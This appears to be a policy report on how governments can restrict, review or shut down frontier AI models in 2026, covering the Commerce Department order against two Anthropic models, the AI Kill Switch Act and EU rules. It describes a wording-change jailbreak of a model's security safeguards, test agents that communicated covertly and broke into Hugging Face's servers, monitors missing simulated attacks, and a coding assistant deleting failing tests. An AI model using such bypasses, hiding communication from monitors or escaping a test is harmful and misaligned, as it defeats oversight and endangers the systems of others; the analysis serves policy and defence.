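The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. It treats the June 12 export controls on Anthropic's models as a threat to every other developer. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted limits that its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called "bad news", and then waited for permission to lift them.

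Critics elsewhere agreed. When Trump signed the order, a writer for the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted that it would lead to licensing. The writer also complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the system "almost vibes-based".

The administration replies that the framework is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A person familiar with the GPT-5.6 request told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that officials weren't suddenly becoming more heavy-handed. The same person said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. If so, fear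 of similar treatment can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation.

The legal position is also less clear than either side suggests. Just Security notes that the order cites no statute allowing compulsory permits, and argues that courts would quickly block an attempt to require them without one. But HSF Kramer explains that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter saying it needs a licence to export a particular product. Officials can therefore threaten a company without a general licensing law.

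A developer can legally refuse a review, but the Commerce Department might respond with export controls, which would be very expensive for a company that earns its money from a hosted model. In practice, the review is probably close to compulsory for the largest American developers, at least when officials care about a particular model.

This gives the government a fast way to contain a model, since OpenAI changed its launch plans without a hearing or a court order. But it is unreliable, because it depends on officials paying attention and a company that went to court might win. The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism, because a president could secretly give only one political party early access to a model.

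The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly. It wants Congress to provide a clear, temporary power to do so, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. By contrast, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, criticised the order because Trump had set out the parts of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

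### Models still inside the lab

The 30-day review in the June order is tied to a planned release. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the prototype would not have triggered a review. OpenAI could have asked officials about it during development, but nothing required the company to do so.

A few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the government had been reviewing. OpenAI released it to the public on July 9, and the break-in began on July 11. Officials had spent two weeks controlling which customers could use GPT-5.6, but the more immediate danger came from tests on OpenAI's own network.

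After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve its security. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. These were serious steps, but OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what to fix and when to start again. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, wants governments to see more of how developers use models internally and to be able to investigate serious incidents.

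The government's main response was voluntary guidance on isolating models during tests, published in October by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and a Commerce Department AI centre. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

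Several of the recommendations address what went wrong in July. Developers should search their test systems for hidden ways that agents might communicate, such as the message board, and write policies in advance for when to shut down a test. Senior executives should be told about the risks and then be personally involved in pausing or restarting work. At OpenAI, it was the on-call staff who advised on June 27 that the test could continue.

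The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. That advice will be hard to follow. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers use AI for almost all of this monitoring because there is too much material for people to read. It might be more realistic to let AI systems do most of the reading and give people a firm rule about when to stop. The guidance is voluntary and sets no fixed period for any of this.

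### Open-weight models

Review before release matters most for an open-weight model, because it is the last chance to act. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Conditions like those officials put on GPT-5.6 would be useless after that point. Guardrails like Fable 5's don't help much either, because people who run a model on their own computers can change it or leave out the filters around it. Reviewers would have to assess how dangerous the model is without any safeguards.

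Trump's order does not exempt open-weight models. Whether the secret framework does is unknown, but the administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). An American developer could publish its weights without asking anyone.

Forcing that developer to wait would be legally difficult. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate open-weight models. It is also unclear whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide.

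*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which the evidence about a model's safety determines how openly its developer can share it. A developer could share a risky model with some researchers while gathering more evidence, though a full public release would still be irreversible.

### Foreign models

The American process has even less hold over a Chinese developer, which has no obvious reason to give the NSA its model a month before release. If the developer publishes the weights, American officials can test them, but by then anyone can download them. Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, so they can't stop a foreign company from publishing its own model's weights.

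The government can use the time before such a model appears. Anthropic predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. By then, the first Glasswing partners, who started in April, would have had roughly 8 to 14 months to fix their software, and those who joined in June about two months less.

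Glasswing gives a small number of organisations a useful head start. It had about 200 partners after its June expansion, while Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need similar tools. Anthropic also says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

In his order, Trump told officials to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to organisations like rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. However, the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury hadn't specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse.

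### The European Union's approach

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the law's test for "systemic risk" (Articles 51 and 52). The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks. A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

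EU law doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, though the European Commission can restrict or withdraw one that is already on the market. In June the White House got a release delayed through an informal request, a step that has no equivalent in EU law.

The EU does better on two of the hard cases, foreign developers and open-weight models. Its law applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, and its exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk. A Chinese company that publishes a powerful open-weight model for European users therefore has legal duties there, although collecting a fine from a company with no European business would be difficult. The law is weaker on internal models because its duties mostly concern models that a developer puts on the EU market. OpenAI's prototype would probably have fallen outside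 them.

### Amodei's proposal to block risky training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the American government to be able to act earlier. In June he called for rules to block unsafe public releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would also let the government block risky training. It would require the leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their labs. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

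This proposal would fill the largest gap in the June order. Evaluators inside OpenAI could have looked without a planned release, and might have learned about the agents' message board in May or June. But they might also have misjudged it, as OpenAI's own staff did. A power to block training would let officials act on a warning, but they would need to be confident enough to overrule a company that disagreed. The proposal wouldn't bind developers in China.

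Sacks, who still advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can afford evaluators and outside tests more easily than a new one can, and Anthropic would benefit if the rules kept rivals out.

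One reply is that the heaviest requirements would fall on Anthropic and the few other companies at its level. A start-up without a much stronger model would not have to wait. This reply is weaker if Congress sets a low threshold, because the requirements would then cover smaller companies too.

The same objection applies to the present arrangement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the August framework, while many smaller developers couldn't read it. A published law with a stated threshold and a right of appeal would at least let smaller developers see whether the rules favoured the big companies, and challenge the rules if they did.

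## Partial restriction: the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The restriction was partial because the order still allowed Americans in the United States to use both models. But Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, so it turned the models off for everyone.

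### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released both models on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company made Fable 5 available to the public with guardrails and gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone. It is unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic about it.

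At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night and left its older models running.

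Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and the two sides then talked daily. On June 26, Lutnick let the organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He kept the ban on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

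The government cut off worldwide access to one model in one evening, then took 14 days to restore the other to selected organisations and 18 days to end the order.

### What the bypass did

Fable 5 refused when Amazon's researchers asked it to check some code for security problems, but it repaired the code when they asked for that instead. Repairing a flaw requires finding it first, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses in someone else's software.

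This account comes from Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the bypass she described didn't unlock Mythos's unusual ability to find several flaws and combine them into a complete attack on its own.

In its first public statement, Anthropic described the results as a few minor, previously known flaws. By June 30 it had added that, in one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

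### How serious was it?

David Sacks gave the administration's account on June 13. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails that separate the public model from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He also said that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks wrote that the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the order once Anthropic fixed the bypass, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He considered a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition.

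Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and nobody had found a "universal" one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It thought recalling models over such a small flaw would stop every leading developer from releasing anything new.

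The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of how severe this bypass was. Anthropic ran the comparisons itself, but GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 belong to other companies, so outsiders could easily have exposed a false claim about them. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who spoke to the technical staff involved, also said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. He organised an open letter against the order, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

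But the administration had better reasons to worry than the letter's signatories acknowledged. Amazon would lose money if Anthropic did badly, so it had little obvious motive to exaggerate. The bypass also took only a small change of wording, so officials could reasonably suspect that somebody would soon find a change that unlocked more. And Anthropic's policy is to block Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically, so the safeguards had failed even if the exploit was trivial.

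It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Its June 12 statement doesn't mention any request to repair or withdraw the model. A writer for Lawfare concluded that the company "blew them off" when officials passed on Jassy's concerns, and an official told Axios that Anthropic had also declined to delay the release. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. These accounts could all be true, since a company that had just finished weeks of testing might well have dismissed a report of a minor bypass. The order came three days after the release, which left little time to reproduce the problem and train a fix.

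There may have been another reason for the order. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the Fable bypass. The suspicion would explain why Lutnick restricted foreigners and included Mythos 5, even though Amazon's report was about Fable 5. It would also fit his June 26 letter, in which he discussed "diversion risks", the danger that a product ends up with someone other than the approved user.

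### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a small AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, it sends the user to Opus 4.8 instead.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is a company's summary of its regulator's opinion, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Commerce's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate two weeks earlier.

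The 99% figure covers one technique, and attackers can try others. Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem, because defenders need the model to find and repair flaws, and that any attempt would make the model less useful to them. She was at least partly right, since Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

The fix may also do little to slow an attacker. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws, so the attacker gets a similar answer unless Opus 4.8 also refuses. If Anthropic is right that the bypass was harmless, this gap doesn't matter, but then the fix did little for security and mostly gave the government a reason to end the order.

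Besides the repair, the government got promises from Anthropic of expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government tests. These promises went beyond what the voluntary review framework required of anyone at the time.

### The legal argument

Congress has never passed a law that lets the Commerce Department switch off an AI model. Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces and which mostly concern goods and technical information leaving the country. For the order to be lawful, four things have to be true:

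1. Commerce can require a single company to get a licence simply by sending it a letter.
2. The provisions that Lutnick cited cover these models and all foreign users.
3. Giving technology to a foreign person counts as an export, even inside the United States.
4. A model that answers someone's prompt gives that person the technology.

Commerce clearly has the power to send such an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But they normally concern particular buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

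The cited provisions are a worse fit. One of them, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is about foreign military intelligence. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran, North Korea or a few other countries. Lutnick applied it to every foreign person without identifying any military-intelligence use.

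Commerce could reply that a ban on the listed countries alone would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian programmer. That is a real problem with a service that anyone can sign up for. But the same argument would let Commerce ban exports of almost any online product to everybody, which would make the list of countries pointless.

Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this section, the president must run an interagency process, with a public comment period, to identify new technologies essential to national security. The Commerce Department must then control exports of these technologies, and can use "interim controls" such as a letter to a company.

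Interim controls let officials act before they have written a full regulation, but GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* allows them only for technology that the government has identified through that process. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had gone through it and, if not, what allowed him to skip it. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they also asked for the technical evidence and whether other companies' models had the same ability.

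If a company in California gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its own office, a well-established US rule treats this as an export to India, known as a *deemed export*. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons, so the rule doesn't apply to them. The definition in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* covers the release of "technology" or source code (the instructions that programmers write), but not object code (the version of a program that a computer runs).

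The most doubtful step is the claim that answering a prompt releases technology. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. Someone who uses Fable 5 types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release by itself.

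Commerce has two possible answers. One is *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy with similar abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to its models. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, then giving access may release the technology gradually. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but under the rules, handing over object code still isn't a deemed export.

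*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the other answer. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and they already control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Instructions that help someone build such a tool could therefore count as technology, and the model plainly gives its answers to the user. This is the better argument, but it supports a ban only on particular answers, whereas Lutnick restricted the models entirely, including their answers on unrelated subjects such as cooking or tax law.

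In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House didn't think existing law covered such use.

The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since the weights are the technology. But those employees were a tiny share of the people affected, and some of them may have been researchers Anthropic needed to fix the bypass. The legal basis looks weak for ordinary customers.

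Anthropic might also have argued that an exception for widely distributed software covered Fable 5. Hundreds of millions of people could use the model, but Anthropic had never distributed its weights, so it isn't obvious that the exception applied.

Other laws wouldn't have helped Lutnick much. The Biden administration had put the weights of some models on the list of controlled items, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025. The Treasury can restrict cloud services under sanctions law, as it has done with Russia, but the Berman Amendment stops it from restricting "informational materials". Section 4817, which Lutnick relied on, also bars Commerce from using that section to control anything the amendment protects, although the *Harvard Law Review* essay describes the export regulations as having no such limit. No court has decided whether an AI model or its answers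 count as informational materials.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, even though it was already suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, makes software for lawyers and is based in San Jose, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It said it would also seek a temporary block while the case continued.

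According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the models were protected informational materials. Lutnick lifted the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

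No judge ruled on that question, so the Commerce Department could send the same letter to another developer. An order this short is also hard to challenge. A developer that loses its main product has to decide within days whether to sue or negotiate, and in June negotiation restored the models before the court issued any ruling.

### How a partial order became a total one

Lutnick's order restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time. It could have blocked connections from abroad, but it would still have had to identify the foreign nationals living in the United States. If a million of them used Fable 5 and Anthropic had a check that caught 99.9%, a thousand would still get through, and each could be a violation of an order backed by criminal penalties. Switching the model off for everyone was the only safe way to comply that evening.

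Anthropic had less need to do this with Mythos 5. Only a few vetted organisations had the model, and most employers know which of their staff are citizens or permanent residents. With a few days' notice, those organisations could probably have limited access to those staff. Lutnick's June 26 letter removed the need for such limits by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees.

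Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. The order would have allowed an American criminal in Ohio to use the bypass but barred a Canadian fixing software for an American company from using the model at all. The British government's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them. Anthropic's complete withdrawal stopped American criminals from using the bypass on Fable 5, but only because the company couldn't do what the order required.

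Even a complete withdrawal had limited effect, because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could have switched to Kimi K2.7 the same evening. Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it.

The order shows that a government can act faster than many attackers if a developer controls the model and obeys. Anthropic switched off its models within hours of receiving the letter, less time than the agents in July needed to take over Hugging Face's servers. However, the letter followed a private warning from a company with close ties to Anthropic, so officials already knew which model to worry about and who ran it.

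### Narrower ways to restrict a model

Lutnick could have asked for restrictions that Anthropic could apply without knowing anyone's nationality. An approved list would have let the defenders keep working, and the other restrictions would have left most people with access to at least one of the models.

| Restriction | Why Anthropic could apply it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only approved organisations | The list is short enough to check | It shuts out the public, and approved accounts can leak |
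| Block a dangerous ability | The block depends on the request, whoever makes it | New wordings get through, and harmless requests don't |
| Limit the speed or amount of use | Every account gets the same limit | One answer may be enough, and attackers can open more accounts |
| Check identity before allowing security work | Only people who want that work need checking | Criminals can steal or buy a verified account |
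| Block certain countries | Anthropic already blocks access from China | Users can disguise where they are |

Limiting access to an approved list suits the most dangerous version of a model, and Anthropic was already doing this for Mythos 5. It isn't foolproof, though, because in April outsiders used information from a data breach to get into an earlier Mythos model.

Blocking a dangerous ability would have matched the actual problem most closely. Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It aims to block everything in the most dangerous group, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power system. It also blocks work that both security professionals and criminals do, such as breaking into a network, which professionals do to test it. It blocks a large share of less risky requests as a precaution and tries to allow ordinary debugging and repairs.

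Anthropic calls the precautionary part its "safety margin" and can make it larger or smaller. On June 12 it could perhaps have widened the margin for a couple of weeks and sent most requests to repair code to Opus 4.8 while it trained a better classifier. Programmers would have been annoyed, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. This would have been much less disruptive than a global withdrawal, and the two sides ended up with roughly this arrangement. A wider margin would not have addressed the suspected Chinese access to Mythos.

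Speed limits would have been less useful against this bypass, because an attacker needs only a few answers to learn about a flaw. They are more useful against agents that work for hours. If GPT-6.2 Astra ran at a tenth of its normal speed, its typical 15.4-hour attack on the Zero Energy test network would take more than six days, giving defenders much longer to notice it. But someone with ten accounts could recover much of the lost time by dividing the work among them. Speed limits therefore work best alongside identity checks, which make extra accounts harder to get.

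Identity checks would let a developer give security professionals more freedom than the public. Anthropic says it will keep blocking the riskier professional work until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. The checks take time to build, so they wouldn't have helped on the night of June 12. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to determine users' nationality. A developer with such checks could obey a similar order without turning off its model for Americans, but hundreds of millions of people might then have to show identity documents to use a chatbot.

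### Deciding when a bypass is serious enough

A government also needs a way to decide when a bypass justifies any of these restrictions. In June there was no agreed standard, so Sacks and Anthropic could reach opposite conclusions from the same report. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A bypass's score depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how hard it is to discover.

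Amazon's bypass would presumably score high for ease of discovery, since it took only a change of wording. But a bypass that adds nothing to the tools attackers already have gets an overall score of 0, however easy it is to find. If weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic's evidence indicates, Amazon's bypass would score 0 and no government would have a reason to act.

That is sensible for a single bypass, because withdrawing one model achieves little when people can get the same help from several others. It works less well as AI improves. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A bypass that let a model discover it in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same bypass today scores 0 because every security scanner can detect the flaw. The lower score makes sense for a flaw that people have had years to fix. But the score for a new kind of attack would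 also fall once several companies' models could carry it out, even if nobody had yet learned to defend against it. Each developer could then truthfully say that its own model added nothing, even though attackers had more dangerous tools than before. A government that used the scale would need to measure the combined danger from all available models as well as the extra danger from one.

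## Full shutdown of a model that its developer runs

Anthropic turned off two models for every customer in a single evening in June 2026, which shows that a developer can shut down a hosted model quickly. But the Commerce Department relied on a doubtful reading of export law to make Anthropic do this, because Congress has never given a federal agency a clear power to order a shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now before a US House committee, would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The European Commission has had a slower version of this power since August.

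### How a developer shuts down a model

A popular hosted model runs as many identical copies, spread over thousands of chips and often several data centres. When a customer sends a request, traffic software passes it to a copy with spare capacity, which works out an answer. Engineers call this last step *inference*. A full shutdown has four parts:

1. Stop inference. The developer stops sending requests to the model and ends the programs that run its copies. This also cuts off agents halfway through a task.
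2. End access. The developer cancels the keys and logins that customers' software uses, so a copy that somebody missed can't answer them.
3. Lock the weights. The developer moves the files to storage that only a few people can open, so nobody restarts the model by mistake or on purpose.
4. Move dependent services to a fallback, usually an older model. Anthropic left its older models running in June, so customers had something to switch to.

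The developer also has to find every copy of the model, including those on the servers of cloud companies that resell it and those inside the developer's own research network. OpenAI took until July 29 to find and stop the last version of the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in.

Stopping the model doesn't undo what its agents have done. An agent may have started ordinary programs on other machines, and these keep running without it. It may also have stored passwords that someone else can use. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account, and that blocks the credentials the agent needs. Blocking credentials helps on systems that accept them, but not on a stranger's computer that the agent has broken into.

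Someone also has to decide when to start the shutdown. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would save the hours its staff lost in July. But an automatic shutdown works only if a monitor detects the problem. Anthropic tested its own monitors on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time.

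### Which companies the bill covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company would have to meet three conditions to be covered:

- It runs an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
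- It offers the system to others over the internet or in a similar way.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after. It would have to consider what the systems can do, how developers release their weights, and the burden on small businesses.

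The revenue condition could exclude the newest models, which are usually the most dangerous. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so Astra earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means a single model, the bill couldn't have covered Astra before January 2027, and then only if Astra had earned $500 million in its first four months. By then OpenAI had a stronger successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. CISA could avoid this problem by treating a developer's whole line of models as one technology, but the current wording doesn't require it to.

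### What counts as an incident

DHS could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", which means that a covered AI system has done one of these things:

- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- done something its developer or operator didn't intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million of economic damage
- hidden an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
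- pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights

None of this counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

Only one of the four categories requires deaths or damage, so DHS could act on a model that had deceived its monitors in ordinary use, even if nobody had been hurt. California's SB 53, by contrast, mostly requires actual harm before a developer has to report anything.

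The last category is so broad that it could cover trivial cases. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program appear to work is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Its developer would have to report this to DHS within 15 days. CISA would probably have to narrow the category or read a very large number of reports.

### The order, the appeal and the penalties

Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one ability or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

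After an incident, DHS would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and could then order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of what happened. The company would have to carry out the order, keep the weights and activity records, warn users as far as it could, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would have to check that the company had complied, by inspecting the site if necessary, and report to Congress.

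The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. DHS would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. If these rules had applied to the June 12 order, Anthropic could have asked for reconsideration by June 14 and expected an answer by June 19. The controls actually lasted until June 30.

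The bill sets no expiration date for an order. It also gives the right of review only to the company that receives the order. A customer like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would have to challenge an order by another legal route.

A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger figure is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that only just meets the $500 million condition. But a company earning $15 billion a year from a model takes in about $41 million a day, so it might lose less by ignoring the order than by obeying it. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which is important because defying a judge is much riskier than paying a daily fine.

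### Where the bill stands

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the new Congress starts in January, which leaves very little time. If the bill fails, he can introduce it again from a better position, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18 and will control the House in the new Congress.

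The main competing bill is the AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. It would also require a kill switch, but it would let the companies decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, saying Congress should understand the technology better first, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the subject, and Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

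Kennedy's version avoids giving the government a new power it could misuse. However, it wouldn't have helped in July, because OpenAI could already stop its agents. OpenAI let the test continue after the June 27 alert and didn't begin stopping it until July 19.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a broader draft bill, under negotiation in September, that would also override state AI laws. Lieu might oppose it, because he has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further than the federal government. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected no progress on Kennedy's bill, on a safety bill from Josh Hawley or on Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

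### Would it have stopped the agents in July?

The kill switch bill from Reps. Ted Lieu and Moran would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the break-in began in a test and the bill excludes tests. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, still presents the bill as an answer to the break-in.

Lieu could reply that the agents left the test when they attacked a real company. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers clearly weren't part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reasonably argue that an entire run of ExploitGym was structured testing.

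A second obstacle is that the prototype most of the agents ran on wouldn't meet the condition about outside users, because OpenAI had never offered it to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale by July 9, but it had no revenue in 2025.

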